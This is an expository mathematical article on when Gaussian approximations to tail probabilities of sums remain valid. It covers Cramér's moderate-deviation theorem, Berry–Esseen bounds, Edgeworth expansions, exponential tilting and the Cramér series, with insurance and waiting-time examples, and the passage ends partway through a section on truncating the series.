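# Regimes of validity for tail approximations: central, moderate and large deviations

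## What does it mean for a tail approximation to be valid?

A tail approximation is a formula for the probability that a random quantity falls beyond some distant threshold. The quantities here are sums, such as an insurer's yearly total of claims, the position of a random walker after many steps, or the weighted sum of inputs to a unit of a neural network. Sums of many independent contributions tend towards the Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the bell curve, which works very well for ordinary deviations from the mean. For extreme deviations it can be wrong by a factor of two or a billion, and a sample drawn to check it will usually contain no extreme values. Probability theory has several formulas for the tail, each accurate over its own range, and the practical difficulty is knowing which range applies.

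The question came out of insurance. Cramér (1938) gave it its present form in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*. He was a mathematician with long experience of actuarial work, and for his risk problems he needed to know the size of the error in treating a sum of claims as normal.

### The standardised sum

Take n independent contributions X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution, subtract the mean so that each has mean 0, and write σ for their common standard deviation. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by it gives the standardised sum,

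Sₙ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / (σ√n),

which has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever n may be. The tail probability at distance x is P(Sₙ > x), where x counts standard deviations of the sum. For 10,000 steps of plus or minus one with equal chances, σ is 1 and √n is 100, so a total of 300 lies at x = 3.

Φ(x) denotes the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most x. The central limit theorem states that P(Sₙ > x) approaches 1 − Φ(x) as n grows, for every fixed x. If x grows with n, the theorem implies only that both probabilities go to zero. Cramér therefore studied the ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian one, and asked how fast x can grow with the ratio still approaching 1.

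### Why sums become Gaussian, in terms of cumulants

Cumulants measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian. They are the coefficients κₖ in the expansion of the logarithm of the moment generating function:

log E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …

The first is the mean and the second the variance. The third registers asymmetry, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of a Gaussian. For a Gaussian the logarithm is exactly quadratic in t, so every cumulant from the third on is zero. (Where the moment generating function is infinite, an analogous expansion of the characteristic function E[exp(itX)] still defines as many cumulants as the distribution has moments.)

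Döring, Jansen and Schubert (2021), in *The method of cumulants for the normal approximation*, list two properties that do most of the work. The k-th cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their k-th cumulants, and multiplying a variable by λ multiplies its k-th cumulant by λᵏ. Adding n contributions therefore multiplies κₖ by n, and dividing by σ√n divides it by (σ√n)ᵏ:

κₖ(Sₙ) = n^(1 − k/2) · κₖ(X)/σᵏ.

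The variance of the standardised sum stays at 1, while its third cumulant shrinks like 1/√n, its fourth like 1/n, and so on. Exponential waiting times with mean 1 have third cumulant 2 and fourth cumulant 6; for the standardised sum of 10,000 of them, the values are 0.02 and 0.0006. Fair plus-or-minus-one steps are symmetric, so their third cumulant is zero, and the fourth shrinks in size from −2 to −0.0002. If all cumulants beyond the second go to zero, the distribution converges to the Gaussian, which is another way to derive the central limit theorem.

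However, a tail approximation can be inaccurate even when the higher cumulants are small. A threshold at distance x gives the k-th cumulant a weight of roughly xᵏ, so its effect on the logarithm of the tail probability is of order n(x/√n)ᵏ. As n grows, this effect vanishes for every k above 2 if x is fixed, but if x is proportional to √n, the effect of every cumulant grows in proportion to n and none is negligible. It is therefore natural to measure x relative to √n.

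### Absolute and relative error

For rare events, only the relative error of an approximation, its error divided by the true probability, is of much use. Suppose a formula gives a probability of one in a million when the true probability is two in a million. The absolute error is only one in a million, but the relative error is −50 per cent, and an insurer who relied on the formula would charge half the proper premium.

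The best-known guarantee for the Gaussian approximation concerns the absolute error. It is the Berry–Esseen bound: for every n and every x,

|P(Sₙ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cβ/√n, with β = E|X|³/σ³.

The smallest possible C is still unknown. He and Cheng (2026) explain in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* that 0.4690 works for every n and that no constant below 0.4097 does. For fair steps β is 1, so with 10,000 steps the constant 0.4690 allows an error of up to 0.0047. The Gaussian tail is already that small at x = 2.6. Beyond that point, the bound allows the true tail probability to be zero and, far enough out, to be several thousand times the Gaussian value.

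A sharper constant would hardly help. According to *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev, 2018), Hipp and Mattner lowered C to 1/√(2π) in 2007 for symmetric two-valued contributions, which reduces the allowance to 0.0040. It cannot go lower, because the sum's distribution function does differ from the normal one by that much. A sum of 10,000 steps can take only even values and equals zero with probability of about 0.008, so its distribution function jumps by that amount at zero. A continuous curve must be off by at least half the jump on one side. This error occurs at the centre of the distribution, but the bound applies the same allowance to every x.

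The following table converts Gaussian tail probabilities into distances. The last column sets the allowance of 0.0047 against each probability.

| Gaussian tail probability | Distance x | Berry–Esseen allowance (10,000 fair steps) divided by that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03 | 4.7 billion |

The distances grow slowly because the Gaussian tail falls roughly like exp(−x²/2), so going from a probability of one in a thousand to one in a trillion only a little more than doubles x. The same steepness makes the probability sensitive to small errors in the threshold. At x = 6, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation changes the probability by a factor of about 1.8.

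Making the absolute bound useful for small tail probabilities would take impractically many contributions. Even with the better constant, certifying a probability of one in a million to within ten per cent would take about 16 trillion fair steps. Cramér had already noticed that an absolute bound of this kind guarantees a ratio of tails near 1 only for x up to the order of √(log n), which is about 3.0 for ten thousand contributions and 5.3 for a trillion.

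The Gaussian formula can still be accurate beyond x = 2.6. For 10,000 fair steps, the exact probability of a total above 475 (x = 4.75) agrees with the Gaussian value to within half a per cent. But evidence for such accuracy has to come from a result about the ratio of the two probabilities. In *Self-normalized Cramér-type large deviations for independent random variables*, Jing, Shao and Wang (2003) treat absolute and relative error as separate lines of research. They group Edgeworth expansions, which add correction terms to the Gaussian, with the work on absolute error, and warn that these expansions can be very inaccurate in the tails.

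### Three zones

Results about the ratio depend on how fast x grows with n, and it helps to have fixed names for the possibilities.

In the central zone x stays bounded while n grows. The raw sum then strays from its mean by an amount of order √n.

In the moderate-deviation zone, x grows without limit but more slowly than √n. The average contribution still converges to its mean, but more slowly than in the central zone. The uncorrected Gaussian formula generally fails inside this zone, typically when x reaches order n^(1/6).

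In the large-deviation zone, x grows in proportion to √n, so x = c√n for some constant c. The raw sum then deviates from its mean by an amount proportional to n, and the average contribution deviates by the fixed amount cσ. The tail now depends on the distribution of the individual contributions, however large n is, and Cramér gave a simple reason. If no contribution can exceed μσ, then Sₙ cannot exceed μ√n, so the true tail is zero beyond that point while the Gaussian tail is still positive. For 10,000 fair steps, the cut-off is at x = 100.

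Some texts describe the same zones by the size of the raw sum, and others divide that sum by σ√n. A "deviation of order n" in the first convention is therefore a "deviation of order √n" in the second.

### A zone belongs to a sequence

All three definitions describe how x behaves as n increases, so a single pair of values for n and x does not belong to any zone. For example, n = 10,000 and x = 10 fit the constant sequence x = 10, which is in the central zone, but they also fit x = n^(1/4), which is in the moderate-deviation zone, and x = √n/10, which is in the large-deviation zone.

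Exponential waiting times make a good test case because their sum follows a gamma distribution, whose tail we can calculate directly. The table gives the true tail probability divided by the Gaussian approximation.

| How x depends on n | n = 10⁴ | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 (central) | 22 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| x = n^(1/4) (moderate) | 22 | 30,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| x = √n/10 (large) | 22 | 5 × 10¹³⁴ | about 10^13,471 |

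Every row starts from the same point, where the Gaussian formula is already too low by a factor of 22. The formula becomes accurate as n grows if the threshold stays fixed, but it gets much worse if the threshold grows with n, even as slowly as n^(1/4). So although the Gaussian is valid in the central zone, this doesn't imply that it is valid at x = 10 for a sum of ten thousand terms.

The phrase "moderate deviations" names two kinds of result, and the middle row also shows why the difference matters. One kind controls the ratio of the true tail to the Gaussian tail. The other, usually called a moderate deviation principle, is much weaker and controls only the leading behaviour of the logarithm of the probability. Fan and Shao (2022) prove both in *Cramér's moderate deviations for martingales with applications*. Along x = n^(1/4), the logarithms of the true and Gaussian tails differ by about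 6 per cent at n = 10⁴, 2 per cent at n = 10⁶ and 0.7 per cent at n = 10⁸, yet at n = 10⁸ the Gaussian approximation to the probability itself is off by a factor of 200 trillion. A moderate deviation principle is therefore not enough to estimate the chance of a disaster.

Labels in the older literature are also inconsistent. Jing and colleagues and the *Cramér theorem* entry in Encyclopedia of Mathematics both class Cramér's ratio theorem as a "large deviation" result, although it requires x to grow more slowly than √n. *From Stein identities to moderate deviations* (2009) traces moderate deviations back to Cramér's 1938 paper, which contains the theorem. Both labels have some justification, since the paper also contains a separate theorem for x proportional to √n, from which modern large-deviation theory grew. It is safest to ignore a cited result's label and check how fast x may grow and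 whether the conclusion concerns a ratio or a logarithm.

### One fixed n and one fixed x

In practice n and x are given numbers, so a theorem about sequences has to be translated to apply to them. The theorem gives the form of the correction and the combination of n and x that governs it, but usually not the constants. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* (2026) is typical. For bounded independent contributions, its formula holds "uniformly" for x up to a constant times a power of n, when n is sufficiently large. The constants depend on the bound and on the number of correction terms. A reader cannot determine from such a statement whether 10,000 is sufficiently large.

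A known threshold can be larger than the number of terms in any sum that anyone will ever compute. He and Cheng prove that the Berry–Esseen bound holds with the constant 0.4097 for all n above a universal value. They show that this value can be taken as 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉, a number with more than 40 quadrillion digits, though they did not try to make it small.

The constants matter because they depend on the shape of the contributions. At x = 4.75, the Gaussian formula is accurate to half a per cent for 10,000 fair steps. For 10,000 exponential waiting times, the true probability there is about 1.4 times the Gaussian one, and for 100 of them it is about 14 times. An asymptotic condition such as "x small compared with n^(1/6)" does not distinguish the first two cases, because n and x are the same in both. Neither case meets the condition, since n^(1/6) is only about 4.6 for n = 10,000, yet the Gaussian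 formula is nearly exact for the fair steps.

Bounds with explicit constants give a guarantee at a given n, but they tend to exist only for special distributions. *A simple wide range approximation of symmetric binomial distributions* (2016) has one for sums of fair steps. For around 10,000 steps, it implies that the probability of each single value, out to about x = 5.8, is at most 18 per cent below and at most 35 per cent above the Gaussian figure. The real error is far smaller over most of that range, but the bound limits the relative error and holds at that n. Where no such bound exists, the asymptotic formula is a well-motivated estimate, and its accuracy at the given n and x needs a separate check, by exact calculation if the distribution allows it.

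## How far into the tail does the Gaussian approximation hold?

If the contributions have thin tails, the Gaussian formula has a small relative error when x is small compared with n^(1/6). "Thin" here means that they satisfy Cramér's condition, which requires E[exp(t|X|)] to be finite for some t > 0, so the tail of a single contribution decays at least exponentially. Bounded contributions and exponential waiting times satisfy the condition, but lognormal claim sizes and distributions with power-law tails do not.

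Under this condition, and for any fixed constant C,

P(Sₙ > x) / (1 − Φ(x)) = 1 + O((1 + x³)/√n) for 0 ≤ x ≤ C n^(1/6).

The O term is at most A(1 + x³)/√n in absolute value, where A depends on C and on the distribution of one contribution but not on n or x. If x grows more slowly than n^(1/6), the error goes to zero. If x grows in proportion to n^(1/6), the bound no longer shrinks, and the theorem shows only that the ratio of the two tails stays bounded. The same statement holds for the lower tail, since −Sₙ is also a standardised sum.

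According to *From Stein identities to moderate deviations*, both the range and the order of the error are optimal, meaning that no theorem covering every distribution that meets Cramér's condition can have a longer range or an error of smaller order. Particular distributions, such as that of fair coin tosses, can do better.

### From coin tosses to general sums

The first versions of the theorem covered repeated trials, in which each contribution takes only two values. Beknazaryan, Sang and Xiao (2019), in *Cramér Type Moderate Deviations for Random Fields*, name a 1929 paper by Aleksandr Khinchin as the first in the field. It concerned the overshoot, the amount by which a sum exceeds a distant threshold once it has passed it. In 1933 Nikolai Smirnov found that the ratio of the tails converges over the range n^(1/6), and that it converges faster on shorter ranges. For example, when x grows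 more slowly than n^(1/10), the error is small even compared with 1/x². Paul Lévy's 1937 result extended almost to √n but concerned only the logarithm of the probability.

Cramér replaced the two-valued trials with any distribution that satisfies his condition, and the range n^(1/6) became a corollary. His main theorem gives the ratio of the tails as an exponential factor and holds for x small compared with √n/log n. The logarithm came from Lyapunov's bound on the absolute error of the normal approximation, which Cramér used and which was of order log n/√n. He could remove the logarithm only for distributions that are at least partly continuous, which excludes coin tosses, so he conceded that his theorem did not fully cover the results of Khinchin and Lévy. A few years later Berry and Esseen removed the logarithm from Lyapunov's bound.

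Feller extended the result to independent contributions with different distributions in *Generalization of a probability limit theorem of Cramér* (1943), and Petrov improved the theorem further in *Generalization of Cramér's limit theorem* (1954). In its modern form, the exponential factor is accurate to a relative error of order (1 + x)/√n for all x small compared with √n. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, adapted from an article by Petrov, describes Cramér's original result as somewhat weaker. Recent papers usually cite the theorem from the chapter *Probabilities of Large Deviations* in Petrov's 1975 book.

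Follow-up work on this theorem began before the 1960s. Hugo Touchette, who published an English translation of Cramér's paper in 2018, dates it to around then, which may be fair for large-deviation theory as a whole. Petrov was still extending the theorem half a century after his first note, when Hu, Petrov and Robinson treated contributions that satisfy Cramér's condition on one side only.

### Why the exponent is 1/6

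Write κ₃ for the skewness of one contribution (its third cumulant divided by σ³) and κ₄ for its fourth cumulant divided by σ⁴. The logarithm of the moment generating function of the standardised sum is then

K(t) = t²/2 + κ₃t³/(6√n) + κ₄t⁴/(24n) + …

For any t > 0, exp(t(Sₙ − x)) is never negative, and it is greater than 1 whenever Sₙ > x. Its mean is therefore at least as large as the tail probability, which gives the bound P(Sₙ > x) ≤ exp(K(t) − tx), where K(t) is the logarithm of the mean of exp(tSₙ). The t that minimizes the exponent gives the tightest bound. For a standard Gaussian sum, K(t) is t²/2, the best t is x, and the bound is exp(−x²/2), which is the main factor in the Gaussian tail.

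Skewness adds the cubic term and moves the best t slightly away from x. Near a minimum, however, a small move hardly changes the value, so to a first approximation we can leave t at x and read off the new exponent, −x²/2 + κ₃x³/(6√n). This argument gives only an upper bound. Cramér's proof shows that the true tail contains the same factor:

P(Sₙ > x) / (1 − Φ(x)) ≈ exp(κ₃x³/(6√n)),

with further terms in the exponent that matter only farther out.

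The factor is close to 1 only if x³ is small compared with √n, that is, if x is small compared with n^(1/6). At x = n^(1/6), the exponent equals κ₃/6 for every n, so the error approaches a fixed percentage and more contributions do not reduce it. If x grows any faster, the exponent grows without limit in absolute value, and Cramér concluded that the ratio for the upper tail goes to infinity when κ₃ is positive and to zero when it is negative. A better proof could not extend the range for a skewed distribution, because the approximation itself is wrong beyond it.

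The order of the error is optimal for the same reason. Well inside the range, the factor is about 1 + κ₃x³/(6√n), so the relative error is of size x³/√n. The 1 in 1 + x³ is needed because an error of order 1/√n remains even at x = 0. For 100 exponential waiting times, P(Sₙ > 0) is 0.487, which is 2.7 per cent below the Gaussian value of one half.

Cramér's condition is sufficient for this range, but so is a weaker one. *From Stein identities to moderate deviations* extends a 1961 result of Yuri Linnik and requires only that E[exp(t√|X|)] be finite, although the constant in front of n^(1/6) is then limited. With heavier tails than this condition allows, a single large contribution can make the approximation fail before skewness does.

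### Contributions with zero skewness

If κ₃ = 0, the cubic term disappears and the fourth cumulant takes over:

P(Sₙ > x) / (1 − Φ(x)) ≈ exp(κ₄x⁴/(24n)).

The Gaussian approximation now holds for x small compared with n^(1/4). This case includes every symmetric distribution with thin tails. For fair plus-or-minus-one steps, κ₄ is −2 and the correction factor is exp(−x⁴/(12n)). *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence* also uses this example. With 10,000 steps and x = 4.75, the factor is 0.996, which explains the agreement to within half a per cent there. Even at x = 10, the true tail is only about 8 per cent below the Gaussian one.

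The improvement is smaller when n is small. For 100 fair steps, the exact probability of a total above 59 (x = 5.9) is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the Gaussian approximation gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is more than three times too large.

If the fourth cumulant is also zero, the first non-zero cumulant beyond the second, the k-th, determines the range. Its effect on the logarithm of the tail is of order n(x/√n)ᵏ, which stays small as long as x is small compared with n^(1/2 − 1/k). The exponent is 1/6 for k = 3, 1/4 for k = 4 and 3/10 for k = 5. It approaches 1/2 as more cumulants vanish but never reaches it, since a distribution whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero is exactly Gaussian.

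### Which way the error goes

Positive skewness means that large deviations above the mean are more common than equally large ones below it. The factor exp(κ₃x³/(6√n)) is then greater than 1, so the Gaussian formula understates the probability of the upper tail. In the lower tail the exponent changes sign, and the formula overstates the probability. Negative skewness reverses both errors. Insurance claims are typically positively skewed, so an insurer who relies on the Gaussian formula would underestimate the risk of a high total.

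Fang, Luo and Shao (2019), in *Skewness correction in tail probability approximations for sums of local statistics*, show both errors in a simulation. They counted the adjacent pairs of successes in 1,500 trials, each with success probability 1/4. The standardised count has a skewness of only 0.138. In a million repetitions, the upper tail at x = 2 was 26 per cent heavier than the Gaussian and the lower tail about 20 per cent lighter. At x = 3 the differences were 48 and 54 per cent. At x = 4 the upper tail was 2.8 times the Gaussian value and the lower tail about 3 per cent of it, though the lower-tail figure is based on a single run, compared with 32 expected under the Gaussian. The terms of the sum are slightly dependent because neighbouring pairs share a trial, but skewness changes the tails in the same directions as it would for an independent sum.

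The rule applies only beyond about one standard deviation from the mean. Closer to the mean, the error has the opposite sign, as with the 0.487 for exponential waiting times, because a positively skewed sum usually falls below its mean slightly more than half the time.

When the skewness is zero, the Gaussian instead errs in the same direction in both tails. It overstates both if κ₄ is negative, as for fair steps, and understates both if κ₄ is positive. For example, the difference between two independent exponential waiting times is symmetric with κ₄ = 3, and a sum of 10,000 such differences has tail probabilities about 1.6 per cent larger than the Gaussian values at x = 6.

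### Six standard deviations with exponential contributions

An exponential waiting time with mean 1 has log moment generating function −log(1 − t) = t + t²/2 + t³/3 + …, so its k-th cumulant is (k − 1)!. Since κ₃ = 2, the leading exponent is x³/(3√n). The exact tail again comes from the gamma distribution.

The total of 100 waiting times has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so x = 6 corresponds to a total above 160. The Gaussian approximation gives this event a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in a billion, but the true probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one in seven million.

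| n | n^(1/6) | n^(1/4) | Leading exponent at x = 6 | True upper tail ÷ Gaussian | True lower tail ÷ Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 146 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 10 | 0.72 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.072 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The Gaussian approximation's errors differ greatly between the two tails when n is small. With 100 waiting times, the Gaussian probability is too low by a factor of 146 at x = 6 and too high by a factor of about 820,000 at x = −6. This is partly because waiting times cannot be negative, so the standardized sum cannot fall below x = −10, and its tail probability is already dropping much faster than the Gaussian's at x = −6.

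The leading factor is reliable only when its exponent is small. It gives 1.07 for a million waiting times and 2.05 for 10,000, both close to the exact ratios. For 100 waiting times it gives exp(7.2), or about 1,340, while the exact ratio is 146. An exponent of 7 is therefore good evidence that the Gaussian approximation has failed, but the factor is a poor estimate of the size of the error.

The Gaussian approximation can still describe how far a sum overshoots a distant threshold when it no longer gives an accurate probability of passing that threshold. Cramér extended Khinchin's overshoot theorem to general contributions, showing that once the sum has passed a distant threshold x, the overshoot is approximately exponential with mean 1/x, as it is for a Gaussian. This holds for x almost up to the order of √n. For 10,000 waiting times at x = 6, the typical overshoot is only about six per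 cent longer than the Gaussian one, even though the Gaussian approximation gets the probability of passing the threshold wrong by a factor of two. An insurer relying on it could therefore estimate the severity of a disaster fairly well but badly misjudge how often to expect one.

### Checking a given n and x

Comparing x with n^(1/6) does not account for skewness, which varies greatly between distributions. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1/1,000 probability of producing a claim. The expected number of claims is 10, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so six standard deviations or more above the mean corresponds to 29 claims or more. The true probability of this is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 760 times the Gaussian value. The exact ratio depends on where the threshold falls between two integers, because the count moves in steps of a third of a standard deviation. At the same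 six standard deviations, the ratio is 2.0 for 10,000 exponential waiting times, and the Gaussian value is accurate to about one per cent for 10,000 fair steps.

The exponent κ₃x³/(6√n) separates these cases. It is zero for the fair steps, 0.72 for the waiting times and 11.4 for the policies. The last value is large because so few policies produce a claim that a single policy has a skewness of 31.6.

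The exponent also determines how many contributions a given accuracy requires. For a relative error of ε at distance x, n must be about (κ₃x³/(6ε))². An error of ten per cent at x = 6 therefore requires about 520,000 exponential waiting times or 130 million of the insurance policies. Fair steps have no skewness, so the fourth-cumulant formula applies instead and gives only about 1,100. The condition n^(1/6) > 6 would give a threshold of 46,656 in every case, which is far too many for the fair steps and far too few for the other two.

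For a fixed n, the formula gives an error of ten per cent at a distance of x = (0.6√n/|κ₃|)^(1/3). For exponential waiting times, this distance is 3.1 at n = 10,000 and 6.7 at n = 1,000,000. Doubling it takes 64 times as many contributions, because x grows as the sixth root of n.

The exponent can be calculated without knowing n. Since κ₃/√n is the skewness of the sum, the exponent is that skewness times x³/6. The same holds when the contributions have different distributions, where n alone is of little use. For independent contributions with different distributions, Beknazaryan and colleagues obtain the factor with κ₃/√n replaced by the sum of the third cumulants divided by the total variance to the power 3/2, which is again the skewness of the sum.

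A small exponent is necessary but not sufficient for a small error at a distant threshold. For example, in a sum of 10,000 contributions that each equal +1 with probability 1/2,000, −1 with the same probability, and 0 otherwise, the skewness term is zero at every x because the distribution is symmetric. Yet at six standard deviations the true tail is about 30 times the Gaussian one. The error comes from the fourth-cumulant term, κ₄x⁴/(24n), which is 5.4 because κ₄ is 997. Both terms therefore need checking. If the contributions violate Cramér's condition, even small values of both terms are little assurance of accuracy, because a distribution can have finite skewness and a finite fourth cumulant but still have a tail heavy enough for one contribution to produce the extreme value.

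## Which corrections to the Gaussian extend its range?

The skewness and the fourth cumulant show when the Gaussian formula fails and can also be used to correct it. The Edgeworth expansion adds correction terms to the Gaussian tail, while the Cramér series multiplies the tail by an exponential factor. Both use the same cumulants and give almost the same answer near the mean. Farther out, the exponential factor extends the range of accuracy from n^(1/6) almost to √n, while adding any fixed number of terms leaves the limit at n^(1/6).

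### The Edgeworth expansion

Write φ(x) for the standard Gaussian density. With its first two corrections, the Edgeworth expansion of the upper tail is

P(Sₙ > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + φ(x) · [ κ₃H₂(x)/(6√n) + (κ₄H₃(x)/24 + κ₃²H₅(x)/72)/n ],

where H₂(x) = x² − 1, H₃(x) = x³ − 3x and H₅(x) = x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x. These are Hermite polynomials, which appear when we differentiate the Gaussian density repeatedly. The expansion starts from the characteristic function of Sₙ, which equals the Gaussian one times the exponential of a series in κ₃/√n, κ₄/n and so on. Expanding that exponential in powers of 1/√n and converting each term back into a probability gives the corrections. Hu, Petrov and Robinson, in *On large deviations of sums of independent random variables*, write out the general term. The r-th correction has a factor n^(−r/2) and uses the cumulants up to order r + 2.

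Near the centre, the improvement is large. For 100 exponential waiting times, the Gaussian gives P(Sₙ > 0) = 0.5, and a single correction gives 0.4867, which is right to four digits. At x = 2, the true tail probability is 2.79 per cent. The Gaussian gives 2.28 per cent, and the corrected approximation gives 2.81 per cent.

To see what happens farther out, compare the corrections with the Gaussian tail itself. For large x, φ(x) is close to x(1 − Φ(x)) and each Hermite polynomial is close to its highest power. The first correction divided by the Gaussian tail is then about

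u = κ₃x³/(6√n),

which is the exponent from the previous section. The H₅ term of the second correction contributes u²/2, and the largest part of the r-th correction is uʳ/r!. The other parts, such as the κ₄ term, are smaller when x is of order n^(1/6). So the expansion multiplies the Gaussian tail by approximately

1 + u + u²/2 + u³/6 + …,

which is the power series of exp(u), cut off after a few terms.

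If u is small, each extra correction reduces the relative error by roughly another factor of u. For 10,000 waiting times at x = 6, where u is 0.72, the true tail is 1.99 times the Gaussian one. One correction gives a ratio of 1.72 and two give 1.94. If x grows in proportion to n^(1/6), u stays constant. The true ratio then tends to exp(u), while the truncated expansion tends to a polynomial in u, so the gap between them doesn't close as n grows. If x grows any faster, u grows without limit and the exponential outgrows the polynomial. Edgeworth corrections therefore improve accuracy inside the range n^(1/6) without extending it.

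A worse problem occurs for negative u, where the expansion can easily produce a negative probability. In the lower tail of a positively skewed sum, the true ratio is close to zero, and the expansion approximates it by adding and subtracting large terms.

### What the Edgeworth expansion guarantees

The usual error bounds for Edgeworth expansions limit the absolute error. *Berry-Esseen and Edgeworth approximations for the tail of an infinite sum* (2010), for example, derives an expansion to any order for sums of weighted gamma variables, with an error bound that is the same at every x. Adding correction terms makes the bound smaller, but far enough into the tail it still exceeds the tail probability, as the Berry–Esseen bound does.

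Such a bound still controls the relative error over a limited range. The Gaussian tail at x = √(c log n) is roughly n^(−c/2), so if an expansion with r corrections has an error smaller than order n^(−r/2), its relative error goes to zero as long as c is below r. The tail results in *Edgeworth expansions for weakly dependent random variables* (2018) cover this range, which corresponds to raw deviations of order √(n log n). For 10,000 contributions, the limit √(r log n) is 4.3 with two corrections and 6.1 with four. These distances are of practical interest, but they grow very slowly with n.

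Hu and colleagues use a bound, due to Osipov, that tightens as x grows, but it shrinks much more slowly than the Gaussian tail. With two corrections, the bound decreases like the inverse fourth or fifth power of 1 + x, so it shrinks by a factor of at most about 17,000 between x = 0 and x = 6. The Gaussian tail shrinks by a factor of about 500 million over the same range.

Unlike the Cramér series, however, the Edgeworth expansion needs only finitely many moments. The results for x of order √(log n) hold without Cramér's condition, so they cover some distributions for which the Cramér series is undefined. But the expansion also requires the summed variables to satisfy a smoothness condition, which excludes variables that take only whole-number values. The distribution function of a sum of such variables has jumps of order 1/√n, which smooth correction terms cannot reproduce.

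### Tilting the distribution

The Cramér series comes from applying the Gaussian approximation near the center of a reweighted distribution instead of in the tail of the original. The reweighting, called exponential tilting, uses an exponential factor to make a rare value typical. Cramér credited the idea to Fredrik Esscher, who had used a similar transformation in a 1932 paper on insurance risk, and many texts call it the Esscher transform.

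Let K(t) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of Sₙ, as before. Choose some t > 0 and multiply the probability of each value s of the sum by exp(ts − K(t)). The new weights add up to 1, because the mean of exp(tSₙ) is exp(K(t)). Large values gain weight and small ones lose it. Under the tilted distribution the sum has mean K′(t) and variance K″(t), the first and second derivatives of K. Increasing t from zero moves the mean upwards continuously, so we can pick the t for which

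K′(t) = x.

The threshold is now the mean of the tilted distribution, and the tilted sum exceeds it about half the time.

Cramér tilted each contribution separately, which has the same effect as tilting the sum directly. The tilted contributions are still independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies to them too. For example, tilting an exponential waiting time gives another exponential with a longer mean. For 100 waiting times and x = 5, the threshold is a total of 150. The right tilt raises the mean of each waiting time from 1 to 1.5, which makes the expected total 150.

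To recover the original probability, we divide the weights out again:

P(Sₙ > x) = exp(K(t) − tx) · Ẽ[exp(−t(Sₙ − x)); Sₙ > x].

Here Ẽ is the mean under the tilted distribution, counting only outcomes above x. This equation is exact. Its first factor is the upper bound on the tail from the previous section, evaluated at the best t. The exponent has a name of its own. The rate function is

I(x) = max over t of (tx − K(t)),

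so the first factor is exp(−I(x)).

We use the Gaussian approximation only for the second factor. Under the tilted distribution, Sₙ − x has mean 0 and standard deviation √K″(t). If we treat it as Gaussian and write λ for t√K″(t), the second factor becomes

exp(λ²/2) · (1 − Φ(λ)).

An absolute error bound is now good enough, because this second factor is not small. For the 100 waiting times, λ is 5, the second factor is 0.077, and the first factor, which is exact, is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. For large λ the second factor is about 0.4/λ, so an absolute error of order 1/√n in it is a relative error of order λ/√n. Applying the same central limit theorem directly at x = 5 would give an absolute error of order 1/√n in a probability of a few in a million.

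The last step replaces λ by x. The two differ by a relative amount of at most order x/√n, and the second factor changes by a similar proportion. After this replacement,

P(Sₙ > x) ≈ (1 − Φ(x)) · exp(x²/2 − I(x)).

The approximation multiplies the Gaussian tail by an exponential correction. Its relative error is of order x/√n, as in the modern statement in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

Döring and colleagues follow the same plan in their proof and give an example in which the error can be calculated exactly. For a gamma variable, such as a sum of waiting times, they apply the tilted approximation to the probability density instead of the tail. The result differs from the exact density by the same factor at every x, even ten standard deviations above the mean. This factor is the error of Stirling's formula for the gamma function, which is about 0.08 per cent for 100 waiting times.

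### From the rate function to the Cramér series

It remains to write I(x) in terms of cumulants. Differentiating K(t) turns the equation K′(t) = x into

t + κ₃t²/(2√n) + κ₄t³/(6n) + … = x.

To solve it for t, start from t = x and correct for the remaining terms one order at a time. Cramér's paper gives the result, which in the present notation is

t = x − κ₃x²/(2√n) − (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)x³/(6n) − …

The derivative of the rate function at x is exactly this t. (When x changes slightly, the best t changes too, but at a maximum this has no first-order effect.) Integrating term by term gives

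I(x) = x²/2 − κ₃x³/(6√n) − (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)x⁴/(24n) − …

The leading term x²/2 is the Gaussian exponent, and the rest, with signs reversed, is the Cramér series:

x²/2 − I(x) = κ₃x³/(6√n) + (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)x⁴/(24n) + (κ₅ − 10κ₃κ₄ + 15κ₃³)x⁵/(120n^(3/2)) + …

Here κ₅ is the fifth cumulant of one contribution, divided by σ⁵. Döring and colleagues give a recursion for all further coefficients, each of which is a polynomial in the cumulants up to its own order.

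The first term reproduces the factor exp(κ₃x³/(6√n)). The second contains κ₄ and also −3κ₃², which arises because skewness moves the best t away from x. For waiting times, κ₄ = 6 would by itself make the upper tail heavier, but 3κ₃² = 12, so the second term is negative and partly cancels the first. The simpler formula exp(κ₄x⁴/(24n)) is correct only when the skewness is zero.

For waiting times the rate function has a closed form, I(x) = x√n − n log(1 + x/√n), and the series follows from the expansion of the logarithm:

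x³/(3√n) − x⁴/(4n) + x⁵/(5n^(3/2)) − …

Döring and colleagues work through the same example with a parameter Δ in place of √n. In one line of the example, they define the series as I(x) − x²/2, which has the wrong sign. Their general definition, x²/2 − I(x), is correct.

### How many cumulants a given distance needs

In practice we have to stop the series somewhere. If we keep the cumulants up to order k, the first omitted term is of order

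x^(k+1) / n^((k−1)/2).

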